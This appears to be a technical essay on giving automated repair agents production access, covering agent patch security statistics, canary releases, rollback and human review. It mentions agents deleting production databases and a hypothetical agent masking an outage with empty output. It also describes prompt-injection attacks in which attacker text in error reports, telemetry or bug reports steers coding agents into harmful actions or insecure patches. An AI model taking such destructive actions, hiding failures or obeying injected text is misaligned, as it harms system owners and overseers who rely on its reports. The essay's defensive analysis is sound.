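None of these incidents is a clear case of an agent deploying a bad patch for a production bug. The deletions came from direct commands, which is good evidence that repair agents should not be able to run such commands. The incidents are weaker evidence that patches are safe, because a bad patch that passes its tests looks like any other bug and the company may never trace it to an agent, whereas a deleted database makes the news.

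### Error reports as untrusted text

An error report often contains text that a user supplied, such as a name, a search query or part of a web address. The agent's language model receives both this and its instructions as text, so an attacker who can put words into an error report may be able to give the agent instructions. This problem is known as prompt injection. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) makes the same point about logs. A cloud provider should faithfully record what its users send, but doing so passes an attacker's words to every program that reads the log.

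An attacker doesn't need an account on the company's systems to plant instructions in an error report if members of the public can trigger the error. Human engineers read the same reports, but they are unlikely to treat text entered as a customer's name as an instruction from their manager.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which misleading telemetry led agents to compromise the systems they were managing. Such telemetry need not look like an instruction, so warning an agent to ignore instructions may not help. In that research, cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked the attacks without harming the agents' normal performance. Teams can also require evidence that outsiders cannot write, such as the deployment history or a reproduction test that fails in a sandbox.

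One defence is to treat outside text strictly as data. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes storing strings such as exception messages in a separate structure, so that the agent's software can always distinguish them from instructions. The model may still follow text in the data field, so this separation reduces the risk but does not remove it. Withholding the text is safer, and an agent can often still diagnose a crash from the type and length of a value, although this fails when the bug depends on the exact value.

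Filters that look for particular wording help less, because they block only the wording their developers anticipated. After a security company reported in June 2026 that error data could carry instructions to coding agents, Sentry added a filter for one specific string, according to VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*.

Because some hostile text will probably get through, a team should also restrict what a misled agent can do. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a security-monitoring system in which a proxy screens everything that passes to and from the model, and a separate validator limits which actions can run. If the proxy misses an instruction to shut down a server, the validator can still block the shutdown.

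An agent can leak a secret, such as a password, only if it can read the secret and send it somewhere. Keeping secrets out of the sandbox prevents the agent from reading them, and restricting network access to a few approved addresses makes them much harder to send out. The PocketOS case shows that giving an agent access to secrets is dangerous even when no attacker is involved.

Access limits do not protect against a harmful patch, because a misled agent can write insecure code using only the access it needs for its job and then submit it through the normal pipeline. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) cites studies in which hostile bug reports led repair agents to write patches that worked but were insecure. The pipeline therefore needs a security check on the code as well as limits on the agent.

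### How often fixes introduce security flaws

Agents also write insecure patches when nobody is attacking them. Sajadi and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench issues. They ran three security scanners on the files before and after each patch, and kept a new finding only if at least two scanners flagged the same file. One researcher then read the code to decide whether the flaw was a plausible threat.

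| Who or what wrote the patches | Issues | Issues with a confirmed new flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 131 | 0.62% |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 0.06% |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 11 | 0.48% |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 0.17% |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 0.13% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 0.13% |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 0.09% |
| Developers, same issues | 2,294 | 2 | 0.09% |

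Llama 3.3 introduced flaws in about 11 times as many issues as the developers did. On the smaller set, only OpenHands was clearly worse than the developers, and the other differences could easily be due to chance. The agents also ran on old models, with OpenHands and AutoCodeRover using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and SWE-agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

These small shares are probably underestimates, because the method discards any flaw that only one scanner detects. At SWE-agent's rate, a company that deployed 1,000 unreviewed patches would introduce about two such flaws, and functional tests would be unlikely to reveal them. For example, one issue asked for stronger protection of stored passwords. The project already used Argon2, a method designed to make guessing slow, but Llama added a new one based on SHA-256, which would still have let users log in as usual but lets an attacker guess much faster.

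OpenHands introduced 44 flaws, 35 of them in just three issues. For one of these issues, it produced a change of more than 500,000 lines, which a simple limit on patch size would have stopped. In general, flaws were more common in patches that touched many files. Most of Llama's flaws appeared in bug-related issues that lacked code examples, the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the bug, so an abstention filter like Google's might keep an agent from writing some of the riskiest patches.

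The figure is higher for pull requests from real projects. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) scanned 675 security-related pull requests by agents and found at least one new warning in 104 (15.4 percent). They used a single scanner and did not confirm the warnings by hand. In Sajadi and colleagues' study, fewer than one in ten of the scanners' findings for Llama passed the later checks, so the share of pull requests with real flaws is probably much lower.

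Reviewers do not seem to have screened out pull requests with these warnings. The published rates imply that about 14 percent of merged pull requests had a warning, compared with 13 percent of rejected ones. Some reviewers may have judged the warnings harmless, but a team should not assume that ordinary review will catch security flaws.

Studies have produced different results on whether agents' code is riskier than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found risky patterns in 2.9 percent of agents' and 4.6 percent of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5 percent, but its typical pull request was several times larger than the others. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) examined 182 repositories up to May 2026 and found that, per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many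 security warnings as people and 1.51 times as many severe ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.33 to 1.70).

Xia and Miller used more recent data and accounted for differences between repositories, so their results deserve somewhat more weight. Neither study confirmed that its warnings were real vulnerabilities, and both cover new features as well as fixes, so they do not establish that agents' fixes are much less secure than people's.

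Agents have more trouble when the bug is itself a security flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Patches from the three best agents passed the original crash test in more than 97 percent of cases. The pass rates fell to between 75 and 82 percent when the researchers tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, and to about half when the patched program also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs.

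The researchers chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions in the stack trace, so these rates are lower than they would be for typical vulnerabilities. In an example from another benchmark, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, arranged a function's inputs incorrectly, and the program crashed later when it tried to read them. The agent added a check where the crash occurred. This stopped the reported crash, but similar code could still crash, and some programs could silently use the wrong inputs. If nobody reviewed a patch like this, the alert would be closed while the vulnerability remained.

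Modern agents can also spread existing flaws because they copy from the code around them, as GenProg did. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 pairs of coding tasks in real C and C++ projects. The two tasks in each pair were identical, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. On average, agents wrote secure code 35.4 percentage points less often when the similar code was insecure. *PRECEPT* (2026) reports that agents that fix a vulnerability often reintroduce the same type in later sessions.

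New code written by AI models often works but is insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to rewrite parts of programs that had once contained a vulnerability, without mentioning security. The models' code worked in 73.6 to 91.3 percent of tasks, but even the best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted the known attack in only 25.1 percent. The rate for ordinary fixes should be much higher, because a repair agent usually changes far less code and these tasks concentrate on places where developers had already made a mistake.

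Asking an agent to check its own work can catch some, but not all, of these flaws. When Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents recognised the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. Telling agents beforehand to be careful about security reduced the copying but did not stop it. A separate security review after the patch is therefore worth the small extra effort, as is a scan that compares the code before and after the change.

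## Gradual release and rollback

Some bad patches pass every test and security scan. A team can still limit the damage by releasing each patch to a few users first, comparing it with the old version, and rolling it back if it does worse.

### From staging to all users

AWS (2021) described its usual release process in comments to NIST, the US standards agency. A change first passes code review and automated tests, then goes through several staging environments. The last one closely matches production, including its alarms. There, the pipeline installs the new version on one machine and leaves the others on the old version for 30 minutes to an hour, to check that the two versions can run side by side.

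The change then enters production in steps:

1. In a region with few requests, the pipeline installs the new version on a single machine, which typically handles at most 10 percent of the traffic.
2. After at least an hour with no alarm, it updates the rest of the region in batches of up to a third of the machines.
3. It waits at least 12 hours, then does the same in a busy region, where customers are likely to use every part of the new code.
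4. It moves on to larger groups of regions, waiting at least two to four hours after each group.

A typical change reaches every region in four or five business days. If a serious alarm goes off during the rollout, the pipeline automatically reinstalls the previous version, often before the on-call engineer has started investigating.

Some of these rules are a poor fit for bug repair. Users would still have the bug for most of a week while the fix spread. The pipeline also blocks new deployments while a serious alarm is active, because another change could make matters worse, but this is often when a repair agent has a patch ready. AWS lets developers override the block when a change is needed for recovery. AWS can also shorten the waits for an urgent fix, but only after its most experienced engineers have examined the change. A team that deploys unreviewed patches has nobody to make that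 judgement, so it would be safer to let the system roll back at any time but release patches only at the normal pace.

### Comparing the new version with the old

Running the new version on one machine is a form of canary release, which Google's *Canarying Releases* defines as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating it. The evaluation needs separate measurements for each version. In Google's example, a new version fails 20 percent of its requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, so the error rate for the whole service is 1 percent, which an engineer could easily overlook.

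Both versions should also run at the same time. If a team replaces the old version on Monday and compares the results with Sunday's, it may be measuring the difference between weekday and weekend users. Google recommends choosing a few measurements that reflect what users experience, such as failed requests and slow responses. Processor use is a poorer choice because it can vary without affecting users, and engineers learn to ignore a canary that often raises false alarms.

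Because the old version is known to be faulty, a bug fix must also make the original error rarer on the machines that run the patch. If a bug causes 600 errors an hour, a useless patch receiving 1 percent of the traffic would still produce about six an hour, and the chance of seeing none in the first hour is only about 0.2 percent. A fix is far harder to check when the bug has produced only ten errors in two weeks, just enough to meet Sentry's minimum for starting Seer. At the same traffic share, the canary would have to run for almost 14 months before a useless patch had a 95 percent chance of producing the error again. For rare bugs, a canary can still reveal side effects, but evidence that the patch works has to come from a reproduction test.

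Counting errors also misses failures that produce no errors. If an agent had hidden Sentry's February outage by returning empty summaries, the canary results would have looked excellent. Shiban and Turbat's *Ship code safely at AI speed with Bits Release* describes a Datadog product, still in preview, that tries to catch such cases by using the new feature as a customer would. It gives the hypothetical example of a shop's chatbot that returns no recommendations, although response times are normal and no request fails. The cause is a permission that exists in staging but not in production, so no test in staging would have revealed it.

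Some fixes cannot go to only a small share of users. The missing index in Sentry's CHECKOUT-P1 example belongs to a database that every request uses, so restoring it affects everyone at once. A shared database can also hide a fault from an ordinary canary test. If the new version overloads the database, the old version slows down too, and comparing the two may show no difference. Google therefore advises teams to check both versions against fixed targets as well as against each other.

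### Expected harm

A simple formula helps show what each of these controls achieves:

**expected harm = traffic share × failure rate × time to detection × cost per failure**

The failure rate is the number of extra failures per hour that the patch would cause if it handled all the traffic. Time to detection includes the time needed to stop the patch, since users are still affected during a rollback. If a patch would cause 1,000 failures an hour, each costing $5, and the team takes two hours to detect and stop it, releasing it to everyone costs $10,000. Releasing it to 1 percent of traffic costs $100.

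| Control | Term it reduces |
|---|---|
| Canary release and gradual widening | Traffic share |
| Tests, a second model's judgement, abstention, human review | Failure rate |
| Separate measurements for each version, automatic rollback, feature flags | Time to detection |
| Backups, refunds, keeping agents out of payment code | Cost per failure |

A canary does nothing to make a patch more likely to be correct. Brooker (2022), in *Software Deployment, Speed, and Safety*, makes this point about gradual deployment in general, which reduces the blast radius but leaves the probability of a failure unchanged. (Brooker is an engineer at AWS, writing in a personal capacity.)

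The terms also affect each other. A smaller canary reduces the traffic share, but it handles fewer requests, so a fault may take longer to appear.

### How long a canary needs

A service that handles one million requests an hour might send 1 percent of them, or 10,000, to a patched version, the canary. The old version fails on 0.1 percent of requests. If the patch doubles this to 0.2 percent, the canary will produce about 20 errors an hour instead of 10. Errors across the whole service would rise from about 1,000 to 1,010 an hour, well within the normal variation of about 32 in either direction.

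An hour or two is enough to detect the difference on the canary. An alarm set at 17 errors in an hour would catch the doubled rate about 78 percent of the time and would go off in about 3 percent of hours with a harmless patch. An alarm set at 30 errors in two hours would catch it about 96 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 2 percent. These figures assume that errors occur independently, but real errors often come in bursts, which is another reason to compare the canary with the old version over the same hours.

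A system that checks metrics every few minutes has many chances to raise a false alarm. LaunchDarkly's *Guarded rollouts* describes a tool that addresses this with sequential testing, a statistical method that accounts for repeated checks. The tool gradually increases traffic to the new version and keeps updating an estimate of how much better or worse it performs than the old one. If the whole range of likely values shows worse performance, the tool treats this as a regression and can roll back automatically.

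Rare faults are much harder to detect. If the patch breaks one request in 100,000, the canary will average 0.1 such errors an hour. The chance of seeing at least one in *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*), which reaches 95 percent after about 30 hours. By then the canary will also have recorded about 300 ordinary errors, so the system can detect the new one only if it sorts errors by type and looks for types that the old version never produces.

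Sending more traffic to the patch reveals the fault sooner, but it does not reduce the number of users affected before then:

| Share of traffic | Time for a 95% chance of seeing the fault | Average failures in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 hours | 3 |
| 10% | 3 hours | 3 |
| 100% | 18 minutes | 3 |

A canary release is most valuable for obvious faults. If a patch breaks every request, the team will notice within minutes whatever share of traffic it receives, so releasing it to 1 percent of traffic does a hundredth of the damage of a full release. A small canary also limits the harm from faults that take a fixed time to develop, such as a slow memory leak, and the harm done during a rollback. For rare faults, the severity of each failure matters more, because deleting three customers' accounts is far more serious than failing to load three pages.

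Teams often set a minimum number of requests as well as a minimum time, because a faulty patch can't fail until requests reach it. AWS gives the example of at least 100 requests to one function, which would miss a fault affecting 1 percent of requests about 37 percent of the time. Keleher, in *You're already running canary servers*, prefers 50,000 successful requests with no server errors. A fault affecting one request in 100,000 would still pass this test about 61 percent of the time, and the test suits only services that almost never fail. A service that normally fails on 0.1 percent of requests would record about 50 errors and almost certainly fail the test, even if the patch were sound.

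There is little evidence of how much canary releases help in practice. Google Cloud reports that Waze, the navigation app, estimates they can prevent a quarter of all its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. The estimate is Waze's own, and Google Cloud sells the tools involved. Even if it is accurate, other controls would have to deal with the remaining three quarters of incidents.

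### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs partly in the core of Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent customers an update that described new suspicious behaviour for the software to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, after it had begun crashing computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Many restarted and crashed repeatedly, disrupting hospitals and airlines.

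CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that could refer to 21 input values when the software supplied only 20. The tests and earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program had never needed to read it. The new update required a specific value, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. CrowdStrike's automatic validator for such updates also assumed there would be 21 values.

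CrowdStrike says it trusted this update partly because four earlier updates of the same type had worked. A team could easily trust a repair agent for the same reason after a run of good patches. People prepared this update, but an agent's patch could also pass its checks because the checks share one of the patch's assumptions.

CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages, beginning with its own computers. But it treated the update that crashed 8.5 million machines as configuration data and sent it to customers without those stages. If it had started with 1 percent of those machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since added a canary stage and gradual rollout for these updates. A repair agent that can change configuration should have to follow the same steps for configuration changes as for code changes.

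Withdrawing the update protected computers that connected later, but did not fix those already crashing. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

Gradual release can also miss a bug if the new code does not run during the rollout. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's report on one such case. In late May 2025, Google released a new feature region by region without trouble, because the faulty part would run only after a certain change to policy data. That change came two weeks later and spread worldwide within seconds. It contained blank fields that the new code could not handle, and the program began crashing in every region. A repair to an error handler carries the same risk, since the repaired code may not run until the next failure.

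### Switching a fix off with a feature flag

Google's report says that a feature flag would have let the company catch the problem in staging. A feature flag is a setting that a running program reads to decide which version of some code to use. For a bug fix, the release contains both the old code and the patch, with the flag initially off. The team can then turn the patch on for 1 percent of users and extend it to more without installing anything. AWS's *Implement change* says that if a problem appears, the team can turn the feature off without rolling back the deployment.

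A feature flag is useful for automatic repair because a release often includes several people's work. Rolling back the release would remove all of their changes, while turning off the flag disables only the agent's patch. But the program then contains two versions of the same code, and someone has to delete the old one after the patch has proved reliable.

LaunchDarkly's *Make your system self-healing* advertises remediation "in milliseconds". A flag may change that quickly, but the system must first detect the fault. In the canary example, detecting a doubled error rate takes an hour or two, so faster switching would barely reduce the harm.

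Off switches can cause outages. In December 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a protection against a serious security flaw when its engineers found that an internal testing tool did not support the change. They turned the tool off with a switch that reached the whole network within seconds. According to Cloudflare (2025), the company had used this type of switch before, but never on this kind of rule, and doing so exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes, until engineers reversed the change.

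Cloudflare's *Code Orange* explains that the company now releases most configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. But an emergency switch loses much of its value if it takes hours to spread. A better precaution for a repair agent's flag is to turn it on and off in staging before the release, under realistic traffic, so that its first use isn't in an emergency.

Recovery can also overload a system. When Google switched off its faulty code, the servers in one large region all restarted and contacted the same database at once. Google had to slow the restarts, and that region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully.

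### What rollback cannot undo

A rollback changes which code runs next but does not undo what the bad version has already done. Brooker notes that this includes queued requests and unfinished work as well as stored data.

| What the patch did | Situation after rollback | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted a database column | The old code looks for data that no longer exists | Stop using the column first and delete it in a much later release |
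| Saved data in a new format | The old code cannot read it | Make both versions able to read both formats |
| Corrupted records | The records are still wrong | Restore a backup or correct them from a log |
| Charged customers twice | The customers have still paid | Refund them |
| Sent a wrong message | People have read it | Send a correction |
| Exposed private data | Others may have copies | Replace any exposed passwords and inform those affected |

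A canary release gives little protection against some failures, because even one percent of requests can corrupt a table that every customer depends on. A code rollback also could not have restored the Cost Explorer environment that Amazon's Kiro agent deleted.

AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how to change a data format safely. Suppose a service stores its data as XML and the team wants to use JSON, another text format. If one release makes the whole change, machines still running the old version will fail as soon as they meet a JSON file. AWS instead divides the change into two releases:

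1. The "prepare" release can read both formats but still writes XML. Rolling it back is safe because no JSON exists yet.
2. The "activate" release starts writing JSON. If the team rolls it back, the "prepare" version can still read everything.

AWS checks that every machine has the "prepare" release before it continues, and usually waits a few days. After activation, the team can roll back one release but not two, because the original version cannot read JSON.

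Even a tiny patch may need this treatment. In another of AWS's examples, servers signal each other every five seconds and close the connection if no signal arrives in time. Changing the interval to ten seconds alters a single number, so a limit on patch size would not catch it. But while both versions are running, the old servers disconnect the new ones because their signals arrive too late. AWS looks for such problems by updating half of a test environment, then the rest, and then rolling everything back, while sending it realistic requests throughout.

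Backups and compensating actions (new steps that offset earlier ones, such as refunds) reduce the damage but rarely restore the original situation. If a team restores last night's backup at noon, it loses the morning's orders unless it can replay them from a log. A refund returns the money but not any overdraft fee the customer paid in the meantime.

The simplest safeguard is to ban automatic repair in code that can take irreversible actions, such as taking payments, deleting records, sending messages or deciding who may see private data. The agent can still diagnose the bug and draft a patch for a person. Ordinary code in the pipeline should enforce the ban with a list of protected files and database operations, and the agent should not be able to edit that list. The list will miss some cases, because a patch to a function that looks harmless may change an amount that the payment code later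 uses.

### Runaway repair loops

A rollback also brings back the original bug. This triggers the alert again, and an agent that responds to alerts starts over with the same evidence and may well write the same patch. Without a limit on retries, the system could keep alternating between the bug and the bad patch.

Even a correct patch can lead to a loop of rollbacks and rewrites. LaunchDarkly's rollout tool automatically rolls back a change if too few users or devices encounter it during any step. A good fix to a rarely used feature might be rolled back every time for this reason, and the agent would keep rewriting it. The release system should therefore record why it rolled back a change, so that the agent can tell a lack of traffic from a regression.

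Every new attempt also exposes users to another untested change. If each patch has an independent 10 percent chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one does harm is 19 percent after two attempts and 41 percent after five. The experiments with small C++ programs showed that blind repeated edits can also damage working code.

Some products respond to a failed release with another patch. In Shiban and Turbat's example, Datadog's agent finds a missing permission and opens a pull request to add it while the faulty chatbot is still in production. This is reasonable if a person decides what to merge. In a fully automatic pipeline, it would be safer to roll back first and run the old version while the agent works on a new patch. If the old version cannot read the new release's data, a person should take over instead.

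Several agents may also respond to one incident. The CHECKOUT-P1 slowdown could set off alerts in the checkout, payment and inventory services, each with its own agent. One agent might raise a time limit, another might add retries, and a third might restore the index. If the errors stopped, nobody would know which change had worked, and the retries might stay in the code and charge customers twice. Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, partly because overlapping canaries distort each other's results. An agent might also mistake errors from another agent's canary for a new bug and start repairing the patch under test.

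Ordinary code outside the agents can prevent most of this by enforcing a few limits. The numbers here are illustrations, and a team should set its own based on its record of failed patches.

- An attempt cap might allow two deployed patches per bug. The system should also count attempts per service, because a patch can change the error message, and the same bug would then look like a new one.
- A rate limit might allow one automatic deployment per service at a time and a few a day across the company. This matters most when an outage at a supplier sets off hundreds of alerts that no patch could resolve.
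- A cooling-off period blocks new patches for a set time after a rollback, perhaps a day. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists rapid follow-on deployments without a waiting period among common mistakes.
- A lock assigns each incident to one agent. Others can add evidence but cannot release changes until that agent has finished.

When an agent reaches a limit, it should leave the last working version in place and hand the incident to a person, along with its diagnosis, the patches it tried and the reason for each rollback. The original bug is still live, so if it is serious, the agent has to page the on-call engineer instead of adding a ticket to a queue.

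## Deciding whether a person must review the patch

Tests, security scans and gradual release reduce the harm a bad patch can do, but none of them catches everything. A person who reads the patch before release may notice some of what they miss. But users have to live with the bug until that person is free.

### Positions on unreviewed patches

Sentry advises against removing the human reviewer, although it sells an agent, Seer, that could do most of the work alone. It says a system that fixes, deploys and monitors its own patches "is not something you should build today", and recommends draft pull requests instead. Seer takes about six minutes to diagnose an error and open a draft pull request. Sentry argues that this is already a big improvement, because most bugs wait far longer before anyone starts on them.

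Block also leaves the decision to ship with its engineers, and Microsoft takes the same approach to security fixes. *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (Jiang, 2026) describes an agent that prepares a change in the background while the team "keeps the final decision on what to merge".

Tane (2026) argues in *Self-improving software is inevitable* that people are the bottleneck, and that software should read its own signals, choose a change, ship it and check whether it worked. Tane, who has spent much of the past decade building monitoring tools, calls people who copy information from a dashboard into a coding agent "meat proxies", since the two programs could exchange it directly.

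This argument is convincing about carrying information, and Sentry's workflow already passes alerts straight to an agent. It is a weaker argument against reviewing patches. Tane points out that automated alerts detect only the problems somebody thought to look for. If a bad patch causes a problem nobody anticipated, the software's check on its own work will miss it too.

Replit's position on review depends on its customers. Cortright presents the Monitoring Agent as an on-call engineer for creators and small teams that don't have one. If the owner turns on automatic publishing, the agent validates a fix, deploys it, and then reports what it changed. Without automatic publishing, an app that breaks overnight might stay broken until the owner wakes up.

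An owner who cannot read code cannot review a patch, so asking them to approve each one would add little. They can still help by trying the broken feature and confirming that it works. But this tests only the app's behaviour, so it would not reveal that the patch had, for example, weakened the way the app stores passwords.

### How much human reviewers catch

*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites the best-known figure, which comes from an old study of an IBM system in which formal inspection found 82 percent of all defects found. Inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines of code, and unit tests found 8. Formal inspection is much more thorough than a typical pull request review, in which one colleague reads the changed lines, so 82 percent is probably near the upper limit for review today.

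The same paper cites research in which reviewers' expertise best predicted how many defects they found, while changes to the review process made almost no difference. Sentry's engineers apply this idea to Seer's patches. *How we built an automated debugging workflow at Sentry* (Parekh, 2026) describes an agent that uses the commit history to find the person who knows the affected code best, then asks that person to merge or close the pull request. In the first weeks, engineers acted on about 21 percent more pull requests. They also closed about 12.5 percent more without merging, in some cases because the reviewer preferred a more comprehensive fix.

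Agents produce more patches than people can read carefully. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites data on 22,000 developers in which the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 percent. At Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, merges on a busy day roughly doubled as AI came to write most of the new code, and incidents rose by about the same proportion.

Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in open-source projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Agents' code may have improved over those months, which would justify both changes, and Yu and colleagues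 did not measure its quality directly. But the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests at least some of them were reading less closely.

Not all the evidence points to careless approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Often, though, no person takes part. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), only agents left reviews on 58 percent of the agent pull requests that received any, and only people did so on 8 percent. (Some maintainers read a change without leaving a comment, so the true share with no human reader is probably lower.)

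The value of a review also depends on what the reviewer does. Two engineers at Bashi AI, a small London company, told their manager that review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or boundary values. They found little value in only reading the changed lines. One of them ran a new test five times, and it failed three times, although it had passed in continuous integration.

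None of these studies measures what share of an agent's wrong patches a reviewer would catch, which is the number a repair team most needs. A team can estimate it by planting known bad patches among the real ones and counting how many its reviewers reject.

### How AI reviewers compare

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured this share for three Claude models reviewing 90 patches that agents had written for Django. All 90 passed the original benchmark tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard based mainly on tests from SWE-ABS. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, but had no internet access. The table shows the results at the highest effort setting in the study.

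| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

At low effort, the models accepted between 65 and 78 percent of the wrong patches. Even the best setting is a weak safeguard by itself. If one patch in six is wrong, review by Opus at high effort raises the share of correct patches from 83 to 91 percent.

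The models may have done better than these figures suggest, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failing test seems to check something the bug report did not require. Accepting those patches may have been reasonable. However, Opus had memorized many of Django's real fixes during training, and Shen and colleagues found that it accepted wrong patches more often when it relied on that memory. They could not tell whether memory was the cause, since those patches may have been harder to judge.

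AI and human reviewers seem to notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared them on files that give instructions to coding agents. Three AI reviewers raised between 1.3 and 3.9 percent of people's 1,912 concerns. The AI reviewers in these projects commented mostly on formatting and broken references, while people were much more likely to point out omissions. The percentages do not apply to patches, because the scoring was strict and these files are not program code. But missing code is a common fault in bug fixes, as in Sentry's European deployment.

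Having both a person and an AI review the patch should help, provided the person does not simply follow the AI. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers who began with a review by ChatGPT found almost none of the planted issues it had missed, and overall they found no more of the planted issues than developers who worked without it. Current models are much better, but it still seems wise for a person to read the patch before reading the AI's comments.

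### Companies that already skip human review

Vercel, a web hosting company, has published the most detailed results. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a language model that labels each change as low or high risk. Low-risk changes, which include styling, documentation, tests and features that are switched off, can merge without a human reviewer. Changes to payments, authentication, security, infrastructure or stored data still need one.

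The company reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed. This is good evidence that reverts are rare among the unreviewed changes, since the 95 percent upper limit on their revert rate is 0.6 percent. The difference between the groups is not evidence that skipping review is safer, because if both had the same revert rate, the chance of seeing none in 671 would still be about 7 percent. Engineers could also ask for a review, and they may have done so for the changes they were less sure about.

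Vercel describes its earlier mandatory review as "theater", partly because 52 percent of approvals came with no comment. That description goes too far, because a reviewer may read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and leave no comment. But reviewers did miss problems. The only rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change that the model had labelled high risk and a person had then approved.

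Intercom, which makes customer-service software, lets an AI reviewer approve 19 percent of its changes without a human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the company reverted 0.53 percent of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39 percent of human-written ones. This comparison provides little evidence about review because it groups changes by author rather than by approver. Agents are also involved in more than 93 percent of Intercom's pull requests, so the few changes people still write by hand may be unusually difficult.

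Both companies' results cover ordinary development, but a repair agent works on code that has already failed in a way the tests missed. Its patches are therefore probably riskier than a typical change to a page's styling.

### A rule for skipping review

A team can weigh the cost of waiting for a reviewer against the harm that the reviewer would prevent. The calculation needs six numbers:

- *p*, the chance that the patch is wrong, given that it has passed the automatic checks
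- *r*, the share of wrong patches that the reviewer catches
- *H*, the average harm that a wrong patch does after release
- *L*, the cost of the original bug per hour
- *D*, the number of hours the patch waits for review
- *c*, the cost of the reviewer's time

If the patch is correct, skipping review ends the bug *D* hours sooner and saves *LD*. The chance of this is 1 − *p*. The team also saves *c*. But with probability *pr*, the patch is wrong and the reviewer would have caught it, so the team suffers harm *H* that it could have avoided. Skipping review therefore pays when

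**(1 − *p*)*LD* + *c* > *prH***

Suppose that 30 percent of patches are wrong, the reviewer catches 60 percent of those, the bug costs $50 an hour, the patch would wait eight hours, and the review costs $60. The left side is 0.7 × $50 × 8 + $60, or $340. The right side is 0.18*H*, so skipping review is cheaper if a wrong patch does less than about $1,900 of harm on average.

These inputs are invented. The next table changes some of them to show which ones matter most.

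| Change to the example | Skip review if *H* is below |
|---|---|
| None | $1,900 |
| Only 10% of patches are wrong | $7,000 |
| The reviewer catches only 30% of wrong patches | $3,800 |
| The bug costs $500 an hour | $15,900 |
| The bug costs $500 an hour, but an on-call engineer reviews the patch within half an hour | $1,300 |
| A rollback has already stopped the harm from the bug | $330 |

For urgent bugs, even expensive ones, speeding up the review is usually better than skipping it. If an engineer can look at the patch within half an hour, the threshold for requiring review falls from $15,900 to $1,300. If the team can roll back or turn off the broken feature, it can wait for the review.

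A cheap AI review also weakens the case for human review. If Opus at high effort did as well here as it did on the Django patches, the share of wrong patches would fall from 30 percent to about 17 percent among those it accepted, and the threshold would double to about $3,800. The case would be weaker still if the human reviewer tended to miss the same faults as Opus.

*H* is the hardest number to estimate, because a few very bad patches can account for most of the harm. Suppose 99 percent of wrong patches cost $100 each and the other 1 percent cost $1 million each. The average is about $10,100, far above the threshold in the example. A team could release 50 wrong patches and still have a 61 percent chance of never seeing a $1 million one. In that case, it would conclude from its records that *H* was $100 and that review wasted money.

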